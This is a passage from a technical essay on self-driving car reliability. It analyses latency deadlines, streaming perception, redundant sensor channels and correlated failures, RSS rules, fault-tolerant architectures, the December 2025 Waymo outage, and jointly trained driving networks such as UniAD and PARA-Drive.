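Many researchers measure latency only up to the 99th percentile. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026), which divides a chip between driving and cockpit software, uses this measure with deadlines of 80 to 100 ms. The paper is right that predictable latency within the limit matters more than the lowest possible latency. But a system that only just meets its deadline at the 99th percentile still misses it in 1% of runs, which at ten runs per second is once every ten seconds on average.

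An overrun in one stage doesn't always delay the command. If detection takes 10 ms too long and prediction finishes 10 ms early, the command is still on time. A single deadline for the whole chain is therefore less wasteful than a separate one for each of the four stages. But the stages tend to be slow together, because a crowded junction gives detection, tracking and prediction more work.

Most missed deadlines must be harmless for the car to be usable. At 3.6 misses an hour, a car misses 36,000 deadlines in 10,000 hours. For an MTBF of 10,000 hours, at most one of those misses could end in a collision, even if nothing else ever went wrong.

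### When the new plan is late

The simplest response to a late plan is to keep following the previous one. A plan usually covers several seconds, so it already includes the steering and braking for the next tenth of a second. *AutoCast* (2021) reuses plans even when there is no delay. Its planner takes 24 ms on average to find a path, but about 10 ms to check whether an old path is still free. This check works only if perception is on time, since otherwise the software compares the old path with outdated obstacle positions.

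Reusing the last command is riskier than reusing the last plan, because a plan for a bend includes the upcoming steering changes, whereas a repeated command holds the wheel at the same angle.

Whether a miss is harmless depends on how much time the situation allows. Rearranging the formula for the latency budget gives the longest delay from which a car can still stop:

T = D/v − v/(2a)

For the stopped car 150 m ahead, the limit is the same 3.5 seconds as when perception misses it. If a person steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s², the car must start braking within 375 ms to avoid hitting them. With the pods' average delay of 184 ms, it would stop 1.9 m short of the person. One missed cycle would reduce that margin to 0.9 m, and with two missed cycles the car would hit the person at 1.2 m/s. With the pods' longest delay, it would hit them at almost 8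 m/s.

Consecutive missed deadlines are therefore the main danger, as consecutive missed detections are in perception. If the computer stays overloaded, the car should slow down, which shortens its braking distance and leaves more time for each decision. It can also switch to a simpler planner or a separate fallback channel. In the pods, radar and sonar can trigger the brakes directly in about 30 ms, without waiting for the main computer.

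Yu and colleagues report that the normal path was in control over 90% of the time, so the override was in control for up to 10%. That may be acceptable at 20 mph, but on a motorway so much unplanned braking would endanger the traffic behind.

### Scoring detectors against the present

Benchmarks usually compare a detector's output with the image it has processed, however long the processing took. In *Towards Streaming Perception*, Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) instead compared the detector's latest finished output with the objects' current positions. They did this for every image in videos with 30 images a second, and scored the results by average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100.

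| Set-up | Time per image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, usual scoring | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| Accurate detector, scored against the present | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector on much smaller images | 36 ms | 5.5 |
| Best compromise | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| The same, with a better choice of images to process | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, with positions forecast to the present | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| The same, with more detailed images | 93 ms | 17.8 |

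The slow detector's results were out of date and the very fast detector's were inaccurate, so the two scored about equally badly. Forecasting, which extrapolated each object's motion to the present, raised the score and made a slower detector worthwhile by compensating for some of its delay.

The better choice of images sometimes meant leaving the detector idle. If the detector becomes free just before a new image arrives, waiting a few milliseconds for that image gives a more up-to-date result than starting on the old one.

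Adding GPUs had a limited effect, because it lets the computer process more images at once but doesn't shorten the time each image takes. In simulation, unlimited GPUs raised the best score only to 20.3. *Chanakya* (2021) reported a similar result with another detector, whose score rose from 13.9 to 15.7.

The fall from 38.0 to 6.2 probably overstates the danger on the road. The test measures how well 2D boxes overlap in a camera image, so a shift of a few pixels can turn a correct detection of a distant car into a miss. Scores for small objects fell from 17.0 to 0.9. A self-driving car records when it took each image and tracks how it has moved since, so it can correct part of the shift. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) later extended the test to 3D positions with random delays.

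*Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) presents a fast detector trained to predict where objects will be in the next image. This works as long as the detector finishes processing each image before the next one arrives. *DaDe* (2022) points out that such a detector can fail badly when processing takes longer, because its forecast is then for a moment that has already passed. This can happen even if the detector is fast enough on average.

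### Slow when an obstacle appears

Delays do the most harm in dangerous situations. In *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in UniAD, which trains perception, prediction and planning jointly but runs them mostly one after another. Driving tests in the CARLA simulator usually pause the simulation while the software computes. Ji and colleagues let the simulated traffic continue, and the car held its last command until a new one was ready. They scored each of 220 short routes from 0 to 100 by the distance completed, with deductions for collisions and other violations.

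| UniAD version | Cycles per second | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant computing time | 2 | 33.5 |
| Constant computing time | 3 | 35.6 |
| Constant computing time | 10 | 37.6 |
| Constant computing time | 20 | 39.5 |
| Actual, varying computing time | 2.3 on average | 30.7 |
| Varying time, without the occupancy module | 2.6 on average | 35.9 |

UniAD scored about 3 to 5 points lower with its actual computing times than with constant computing times of a similar average length. The main cause was a step that adjusts the car's path to avoid collisions. This step takes more than 150 ms and runs only when the occupancy module, which forecasts which areas will be occupied, finds a possible collision. The software therefore slowed down when an obstacle appeared ahead.

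Removing the occupancy module raised the score by 17%, although the module is meant to make driving safer. The comparison is imperfect because removing the module also shortened the average cycle and changed the information available to the planner. But the new score is close to UniAD's score with constant times, which is consistent with delays having lowered the original score. Parallel designs such as PARA-Drive can shorten the chain, but a module can still be slow in difficult scenes.

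Ji and colleagues found only a gradual decline with constant delays. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a sharp drop. Cars completed at least 92% of their routes with up to 100 ms of added delay, but with 200 ms they completed at most 8% and collided on 83% to 100%. The two studies used different networks and routes, so they don't establish a single latency limit. UniAD also scored only about 40 out of 100 at its best, and its other mistakes may have hidden part of the effect of delay.

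### A larger model or a faster one?

Larger networks and higher-resolution images usually improve detection but increase processing time. Lin and colleagues cite a detector whose accuracy rose from 80.3% to 87.4% when the image resolution doubled. None of their hardware designs could process the highest resolution they tried within 100 ms.

Suppose a larger network needs an extra 100 ms but detects stopped cars at 170 m instead of 150 m. At 30 m/s, the car travels 3 m during the delay but gains 20 m of detection range, so the larger network is better. If a person steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead, the longer range doesn't help and the delay can cause a collision. The best choice therefore depends on the scene, as *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) found when it adjusted the settings while driving. *SlackDrive* (2026) applies this idea to newer driving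 models by choosing the amount of computation at each step, and its evaluation counts a plan only if the plan is ready in time.

Increasing speed can also reduce accuracy too much. Ji and colleagues optimised the code of the version without the occupancy module, which then ran at 22 cycles a second and scored 38.9. Storing all the network's numbers less precisely raised the speed to 31 cycles a second, but the score fell to 29.6. Limiting the lower precision to the layers that extract features from the images worked better, giving 28 cycles a second and a score of 36.6. The extra speed brought little benefit, since the score had hardly improved beyond 20 cycles a second in the earlier tests.

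### Models that reason before they steer

Vision-language-action (VLA) models make it much harder to balance quality and speed. They combine a language model with camera input and driving output, and many write a short explanation before choosing a path. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) described computing times below 50 ms as a requirement these models did not yet meet.

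*AutoMoT* (2026) compares its own model with three earlier ones. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures NVIDIA's 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 and then accelerates it. *AUGUstus* (2026) includes a measurement from a real vehicle.

| Model | Time per decision | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, slow mode | 10.5 s | 316 m |
| OpenEMMA | 7.7 s | 230 m |
| AutoVLA, fast mode | 1.1 s | 32 m |
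| Alpamayo 1.5 | 717 ms | 22 m |
| SimLingo | 430 ms | 13 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | 151 ms | 4.5 m |
| AutoMoT, reasoning and action together | 117 ms | 3.5 m |
| AUGUstus, without explanation | 83 ms | 2.5 m |
| AutoMoT, reasoning and action separate | 37 ms | 1.1 m |

The models ran on different hardware (Alpamayo used a workstation GPU, for example), so small differences between their figures mean little. The figures are also averages or single values rather than 99.99th percentiles, so they don't show how often a model would miss a deadline.

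Generating about 16 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning took 272 of Alpamayo's 717 ms. Each token took roughly 17 ms, during which a car at 30 m/s travels half a metre. If a complicated scene needs a longer explanation, the car again reacts more slowly when it has less time.

FlashDrive reduced the reasoning time to 58 ms by having a small network draft several tokens at once for the large one to check. It also reused results from processing earlier images, skipped some steps in calculating the path and stored most of the model's numbers at lower precision. The average error of the best of six paths grew by only 0.08 m. The model still makes only 6.6 decisions a second, short of the usual ten.

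Memory can be a limit too. *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that Orion, another VLA model, couldn't run on a test vehicle alongside the regular driving software because the GPU had too little memory. It ran only after part of the work moved to the main processor.

Some developers take the reasoning out of the control loop. *RT-VLA* (2026) trained a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model produces explanations only on request. It drove about as well as SimLingo in simulation and was almost 45 times faster without language. AUGUstus also explains its decisions only after making them, since a 166-token explanation takes about 4.5 seconds. These explanations may help an engineer, but they come too late to improve the decision.

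Others run slow reasoning and fast control side by side. LMDrive, an older 7-billion-parameter model, computed a command at every second simulator step and repeated it in between. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) adds a 337-million-parameter network that chooses an action at every step using the large model's latest stored results, so the car no longer has to repeat old commands. AutoMoT gets from 117 ms to 37 ms in a similar way.

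The car can respond in the shorter time only when the small network recognises the situation by itself, as it may with a braking car. A police officer's hand signal may need the large model, and then the car has to wait for it. If that model takes 200 ms per pass and starts again immediately, its latest result can be based on an image up to 400 ms old, and at 30 m/s the car travels 12 m in that time.

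## Can redundant channels and independent checks stop errors from compounding?

The low-speed pods in the latency example can brake on a radar echo without waiting for the main computer. They have two channels for this one task, so they fail to brake only if both miss the obstacle.

Whether failures coincide matters much more for parallel channels than for stages in series, where one faulty stage can be enough to cause a failure. If two parallel channels each miss 0.1% of obstacles, both miss one obstacle in a million when their misses are independent, but one in a thousand when they always miss the same ones.

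### Mobileye's bound for three channels

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed using parallel channels to reach their target of 10⁻⁹ and to test for it. In their scheme, engineers separately build three perception subsystems, each using a different technology. Each subsystem judges whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. The car therefore overlooks a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it, and reacts to a false danger only if at least two report one.

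Let p be the highest probability that any subsystem misses a danger, and also the highest probability that it invents one. For any two subsystems, the scheme assumes

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(one misses) × P(the other misses) ≤ c × p²

The factor c is 1 if the errors are independent and larger if they tend to occur together. Three subsystems form three pairs, so the probability that some pair misses a danger together is at most 3cp². The same reasoning gives 3cp² for invented dangers, and adding the two gives

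P(failure) ≤ 6cp²

| c | Chance that a second channel errs when one has | Bound for p = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The car meets the target with c = 1, but with c = 100 the bound is 60 times too high. At p = 10⁻⁵, c can be at most about 1.7, so when one channel errs, a given second channel must make the same error in no more than about 1 case in 60,000.

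The scheme is attractive because p is much easier to test than the final failure rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that on the order of 10⁵ hours of data would be enough, instead of 10⁹.

### An hour or a single situation?

The target is a probability per hour, but in the derivation each subsystem judges a single situation. The paper also puts the data needed at 10⁵ hours in its introduction but at 10⁵ "examples" in the derivation, which is a large difference.

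Suppose p = 10⁻⁵ applies to one cycle. Each channel then misses a danger about once every three hours. Even with c = 1, the bound of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle becomes 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour over 36,000 cycles, about 20,000 times the target.

If p applies to an hour, the bound is too pessimistic for independent errors because it treats two channels as failing together even when their errors occur 40 minutes apart. If independent errors each last one second, they overlap about 1,800 times less often than the bound allows.

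This reduction does not apply to errors with a shared cause. Low sun can blind two cameras in the same second, however short the period over which engineers measure p. Since c compares joint errors with chance overlaps, the same shared cause gives a much larger c when p is measured per second than when it is measured per hour. A small c therefore means little unless the period is stated. The calculations below measure p per hour, which fits the claim of 10⁵ hours.

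### What separate tests leave out

Testing each channel alone measures p, its hourly rate of missing a danger, but not c, how often another channel would miss the same danger. A channel with p = 10⁻⁵ misses a danger about once in 100,000 hours, and one miss is too little data to estimate c.

To show with 95% confidence that a second channel shares fewer than 1 in 60,000 of the first one's errors, engineers would need to observe about 180,000 of those errors and find that the second channel shared none. At one error every 100,000 hours, that would take 18 billion hours of driving with both channels recording. The scheme was meant to cut testing from one billion hours to 100,000, but this reduction depends on the channels rarely sharing errors, which engineers cannot verify with 100,000 hours of data.

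Engineers can learn something about c with less testing by choosing heavy rain, glare or darkness, where errors are frequent. These tests show how the channels behave under known causes of error, but not under causes that nobody thought to test.

Reliability engineers often describe shared causes with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each channel's failures hits both channels at once. For two channels that each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is roughly

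β × 10⁻⁵ + (10⁻⁵)²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁶ |

If only 1% of failures are shared, the pair fails a thousand times as often as independent channels would. The pair still fails only a hundredth as often as either channel alone, so redundancy is well worth having, but further improvement becomes slow. Making each channel fail a tenth as often reduces independent double failures a hundredfold but shared failures only tenfold, and a third channel does not help against a cause that disables all three.

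### Why separately built versions fail together

Software engineers studied whether redundant programs fail independently long before self-driving cars. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 programs to the same specification. The programs decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million test cases, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed, about ten times as many cases as independent failures would have produced.

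Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to fail on the same ones even if they never communicate. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Averaged over all inputs,

P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(two versions fail together) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance of θ is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose two channels share no code, sensor or training data. One driving situation in a thousand is hard, and each channel fails in 1% of the hard situations and never in the others. Each channel then has p = 10⁻⁵, but both fail together with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷, so c = 1,000.

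Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions built by different methods, A and B, which may find different inputs difficult:

P(A and B fail together) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if each is strong where the other is weak, in which case the pair does better than independent versions would. In the driving example, c falls from 1,000 to 100 if only a tenth of one channel's hard situations are also hard for the other, and to zero if none are.

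Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* that US aviation guidance discouraged relying mainly on separately written versions of the same software to make it reliable, because their benefit is hard to quantify.

Neural networks also tend to make errors on the same inputs. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained networks to classify small images such as handwritten characters, varying the training data, network design and starting values. Even the most diverse networks made errors with a correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together.

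For two channels with the same p, a correlation ρ converts to

c = 1 + ρ × (1 − p)/p

At p = 10⁻⁵, a correlation of 0.60 would mean c = 60,000, and even 0.01 would mean c = 1,000. The 0.60 figure may not carry over to cars, since it comes from toy tasks on which networks err far more often than once in 100,000 tries. But the assumption is still demanding, because keeping c below 1.7 would require a correlation under 7 in a million.

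Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make independent errors. This could reduce the average correlation between their errors to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same 3D digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough to obtain the full reduction in the test data needed. These results support using different sensors, but not assuming that this makes the errors independent.

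### Cameras in one channel, radar and lidar in the other

Most developers use sensor fusion, which combines data from all sensors into a single model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a different design, with one channel for cameras and another for radar and lidar. Each channel builds its own model and has to detect everything that matters. To make sure each channel could drive a car alone, Mobileye ran one fleet of test cars with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar.

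Shashua compared redundant channels to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, and asked how likely both are to crash at the same moment. The comparison works for software bugs, but less well for failures with a shared cause, such as water damaging both phones.

According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a fused system would need hundreds of millions of hours of validation data after every software update, while separate channels need tens of thousands. The square root of 10⁸ is 10⁴, so these figures are consistent with assuming that the channels fail independently or nearly so.

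Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that sensors fail in different ways. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, which seldom cause camera errors. Fog, heavy rain and snow impair both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there (ghosts) because its light reflects off particles in the air. The bound treats misses and ghosts separately, so these would not count as the same error. Ghosts in fog would also be less dangerous, because the car would already have slowed down in response to the lidar's warnings.

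In Littlewood and Miller's terms, this is a plausible argument for low or negative covariance in many conditions, but it is not a measurement. Dense fog also weakens lidar echoes, so lidar can miss a distant car at the same time as the camera. A dark, unusually shaped object at night may be hard for both to detect. Both channels can also fail from a shared cause outside the sensors, such as an outdated map, a power fault or training data that lacks the same kind of object.

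There is little public data on how often camera, lidar and radar miss the same object in traffic. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites 2019 papers by Berk, Straub and colleagues on using redundant sensors to assess reliability, and on whether this requires a reference truth, such as human labels.

Without a reference truth, comparing sensors cannot by itself show how many objects they all missed, because an object that no sensor reports produces no disagreement. Suppose camera and lidar both report the same 100,000 objects, the camera alone reports another 100, and lidar alone reports another 100. If their misses are independent, both missed an estimated 100 × 100/100,000 = 0.1 objects. If their misses are linked, the number could be 50, and the comparison would look the same. Engineers therefore have to assume how the misses are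 related or get the truth from another source.

Mobileye's product also has two channels, not the three assumed in the bound, so there is no majority when they disagree. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports a danger, it overlooks a danger only when both miss it, but it reacts to ghosts from either channel. With a ghost rate of p = 10⁻⁵ per hour in each channel, the car would brake for no reason about once every 50,000 hours. If it brakes only when both channels report a danger, it rarely reacts to ghosts, but a miss by either channel is enough to cause a failure. Törngren and colleagues raise disagreement as a general objection to duplicating the main driving system.

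Fusion can detect objects that separate channels would miss. A faint shape in the camera image and a weak radar echo from the same direction may together be enough to identify a stopped car, even though neither channel would report it alone. Keeping the channels separate can therefore raise p while lowering c.

### A simple checker over a complex planner

A second channel may need only to detect when the first is about to do something dangerous and stop the car safely. Checking a proposed path for collisions is much simpler than finding a good one, so engineers can write a checker in conventional code and analyse it thoroughly.

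Control engineers have long used this idea in the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller, a simpler and more trustworthy one, and a decision module that switches to the simple controller when the system approaches an unsafe state. In *Synergistic Redundancy*, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) point out that aircraft use Simplex for stability control, but nobody had managed to build a simple safety controller that could do everything a self-driving car needs. Such a controller would have to include most of the complex software it was supposed to guard.

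Bansal and colleagues therefore guard against one type of error, a missed obstacle. Baidu's Apollo software, which relies on neural networks, drives the car. A separate safety layer uses a conventional algorithm to group lidar points into obstacles without trying to identify them, and it can override Apollo if it finds an obstacle that Apollo has missed. Detecting obstacles without classifying them would have been useful in Tempe, where the changing labels kept erasing the pedestrian's motion history. Bansal and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, and its guarantees hold only within stated limits of the sensor and the algorithm.

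The value of a checker depends on its information. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path once every 1,000 hours and the checker stops 99.9% of these paths. The car then follows a dangerous path once in a million hours. Now suppose that 10% of the dangerous paths result from objects missing from the object list, and the checker uses the same list. It stops none of those, so the interval falls to about 10,000 hours:

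10⁻³ × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 10⁻⁴ per hour

A tenth of the errors therefore cancels 99% of the checker's benefit. Giving the checker its own sensors and perception avoids this but makes the checker more complex.

Törngren and colleagues warn that stopping can be a dangerous fallback in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel, so their supervisor must also be able to steer to the roadside. It has to judge situations in much the same way as the main channel, or it will intervene when nothing is wrong. This conflicts with their principle of avoiding common causes of failure, because the more similarly two channels judge situations, the more likely they are to share a mistake.

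### What the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules guarantee

Mobileye checks planning with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses five common-sense rules as formulas: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, be careful where the view is blocked, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The rule for following another car shows how it works. The car behind has speed v_r and the car ahead has speed v_f. In the worst case, the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the rules assume possible, b_max. The car behind may still accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b_min or more. The minimum safe distance is

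d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)²/(2 × b_min) − v_f²/(2 × b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. As an example, take two cars at 30 m/s with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The safe distance is 79 m. For a stopped car ahead, it is 135 m.

When the distance falls below d, the car behind must limit its acceleration during the response time and then brake at b_min or more. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead. It starts at a safe distance, and each time the distance becomes unsafe, the required braking prevents a collision until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. They extend the rules to junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and prove that no collisions would occur if all road users followed them.

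The proof depends on the chosen values, and the guarantee no longer holds if the car ahead brakes harder than b_max. Raising b_max to 10 m/s² increases the safe distance in the example from 79 m to 90 m. With an unlimited b_max, the car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they determine how safe the car is and whether it can keep up with traffic.

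Even with the right values, RSS guarantees only that the car will not be to blame. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, it may kill the pedestrian even though it has followed the rules. RSS also lets the car assume that people hidden behind parked vehicles won't run out faster than a set limit.

The guarantee also assumes correct perception, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a sensing mistake can still cause an accident. Some mistakes leave the car enough room to stop. If perception overestimates every distance by a third, the car in the example does not treat a stopped car as dangerous until the true distance is about 102 m, instead of 135 m. It then has to brake at up to 5.6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², which is possible on a good road. If perception misses the stopped car altogether, RSS never triggers braking because it has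 no distance to put into its formula.

Mobileye filters both of its world models through the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules, so a flaw in those rules could also cause both channels to fail together. For example, an assumption about other drivers that is wrong for icy roads would affect both channels.

### Four architectures for motorway driving

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) uses a probabilistic model to compare four designs for a Level 4 motorway pilot. Two of its authors work at TTTech Auto, a supplier of vehicle safety software.

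| Architecture | How it works | Typical response to a first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Triple modular redundancy | Three complete channels propose a path, and simple voters look for a majority | Continues with the other two |
| Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback | One system drives, another checks, and a third can stop the car | Stops the car |
| Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback | The main system and the fallback each have their own checker | Continues while the main layer works |
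| AD-EYE | One channel drives, while a second sets limits for it and contains a fallback | Usually stops the car |

Every complex part failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and every simple part, such as a voter, at 10⁻⁶. In the baseline, 12.5% of the complex parts' failures had a common cause. A failed complex part gave wrong outputs in 30% of cases and no output in the rest. If no usable path remained, the car carried out a stored emergency manoeuvre, which succeeded 85% of the time.

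Over 35,000 hours of operation, the layer-wise design was the safest overall, followed by the channel-wise one. Triple redundancy kept the car running longest, but only if the three channels seldom disagreed. Correct channels can disagree because there is often more than one reasonable path. When such disagreements occurred once every 10,000 hours, triple redundancy was the least safe design, because each one triggered the emergency manoeuvre. Mobileye's three subsystems vote on whether a situation is dangerous, and it is much easier to reach a majority on that than on which path to take.

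Drago and colleagues varied the share of common-cause failures between 5% and 20%, but did not test zero. The mean time to failure increased as this share rose, which looks odd. The ranking of the designs by mean time to failure didn't change, and neither did the long-run balance between safe and unsafe outcomes.

The odd result occurs because the model keeps each part's total failure rate fixed. One shared failure therefore replaces two or three separate ones, and the first failure comes later on average. The measure also counts a safe stop as a failure.

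The model also assumes that failed parts are never repaired. After 35,000 hours, each complex part has about a 30% chance of having failed, so independent failures often accumulate and common causes add little. In a real fleet, mechanics would repair failed parts. If they did so after every ten-hour day, two given parts would fail independently on the same day at a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. If 5% of failures hit both parts, shared failures would occur at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 500 times as often. The study is useful for comparing how designs respond to failures, but it doesn't show that common causes are unimportant in a car that is regularly repaired.

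The emergency manoeuvre limits safety as well. In the channel-wise design, a silent checker is enough to trigger it. With the baseline values, this alone leads to an unsafe state at a rate of

10⁻⁵ × 0.7 × 0.15 ≈ 10⁻⁶ per hour

An unsafe state is not necessarily a fatal crash, but a car aiming for 10⁻⁹ would need a far more dependable last resort. Drago and colleagues estimated the failure rates and have not checked the model against real vehicles, so the ranking is more informative than the absolute figures.

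### San Francisco, December 2025

A common cause can also affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025 (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025), a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and that some Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

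Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the car sometimes requests a confirmation check before it proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

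The confirmation check is a sensible safeguard when requests arrive independently, and Waymo says it worked in smaller outages. As an invented example, suppose 20 people each answer a request in 30 seconds, for a total of 2,400 an hour. If 800 cars each send one request an hour, staff are busy a third of the time. If a power cut makes every car send ten an hour, 8,000 requests arrive and the backlog grows by 5,600 an hour. A backup with plenty of spare capacity for separate failures can therefore be overwhelmed by a shared one.

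An average failure rate hides this kind of event. If one car gets stuck each day for a thousand days, the average is the same as if a thousand cars get stuck on one afternoon over the same period, but only the second case blocks a city and its emergency services. Human drivers also slow down at dark traffic signals, but they don't have to wait for a shared control room to respond.

Waymo responded with a software update that gives all its cars information about regional outages, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog in the next power cut. It also means more cars will decide on their own at the same time, and since they all run the same software, a mistake in how it handles dark junctions could appear across the whole fleet on the same day.

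## Does training the chain as one network remove the problem?

Unlike redundancy, which adds a second chain, joint training changes the chain itself. In a modular pipeline, perception gives planning a list of detected objects, and planning has no access to anything missing from it. For example, if the camera picks up a faint shape 150 m ahead that the detector rates as 40% likely to be a stopped car, and the list includes only objects rated above 50%, the shape is left out. In a jointly trained system, planning can receive perception's features, the numbers from which perception makes its list, and these can still contain traces of the shape.

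Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce the error in its output, and joint training also changes these adjustments. A separately trained detector is adjusted about as much for missing a car behind the vehicle as for missing one in its path. When the stages form one network, errors in the planned path also lead to adjustments in perception, so misses that spoil the path have more effect on its training.

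### UniAD, 2023

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes UniAD, a network that combines five tasks: tracking objects, mapping the road, forecasting paths, forecasting occupied areas, and planning. The tasks exchange queries, which are rows of learned numbers. Each tracked object has its own query, which can hold more information than a box with a position and size. The team trained perception alone for six rounds and then the whole network for 20, because this made training more stable.

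UniAD was tested in open loop on the nuScenes recordings. The network planned three seconds ahead, and its path was scored against the human driver's path and the recorded positions of other road users.

| Version | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| All five tasks, sharing features but otherwise separate | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| UniAD without occupancy forecasts | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
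| Complete UniAD | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

The version whose five tasks shared features but were otherwise separate collided more often than the version that only planned, so sharing features was not enough. The improvement came from linking the tasks and adding both kinds of forecast.

Joint training hardly improved perception. The tracking score was 0.348 for tracking trained alone and 0.358 in the complete network, which still found fewer than half of the objects. Joint training mainly helped planning cope with imperfect perception. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which the planned path stayed reasonable although tracking had missed objects or got their direction badly wrong. They also report failures with large trucks and trailers, which are rare in the data.

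### PARA-Drive and the value of each link

In *PARA-Drive* (2024), Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues tested which of UniAD's modules and links were necessary. They removed the link from mapping to path forecasting, which passed on noisy lane data, and the final step, which pushes the planned path away from areas forecast to be occupied. The collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.13%, and the average path error fell from 0.83 m to 0.53 m. The final step is the slow one that delayed UniAD when an obstacle appeared ahead. It had reduced collisions in UniAD's own tests, but Weng and colleagues found that it often produced zigzag paths near several objects.

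They also compared rich features with compact outputs as input to planning.

| What planning receives, besides the navigation command | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.66 m | 5.88% |
| Object boxes | 1.10 m | 0.97% |
| Object queries | 0.54 m | 0.14% |
| Object queries and the shared bird's-eye-view features | 0.53 m | 0.13% |

Replacing boxes with queries cut collisions by a factor of seven. This is the most direct evidence that rich features help, but it probably overstates the advantage over a real modular car. The planner that received boxes had no map, though a modular planner would normally get lanes as well as objects. The queries could have absorbed some information about the road from the shared features.

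The final PARA-Drive design runs mapping, forecasting and planning side by side. Planning uses only the shared features and data about the car's own motion, so engineers can switch off the other modules while the car drives. With them off, PARA-Drive runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. Including the modules in training still improves planning. Removing occupancy forecasting from this parallel design raised the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.64%, and removing path forecasting raised it to 0.60%. Removing mapping did not increase collisions, but it raised the share of planned points outside the correct lane from 1.2% to 3.0%.

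### How open-loop scores mislead

All of PARA-Drive's results come from open-loop tests, which Weng and colleagues name as a limitation. They also found serious flaws in how researchers had scored such tests. UniAD's method counted false collisions in 0.38% of cases even when it scored the human drivers' recorded paths. It did not account for which way the car was facing, and it divided the road into squares half a metre wide. Correcting both flaws removed all the false collisions.

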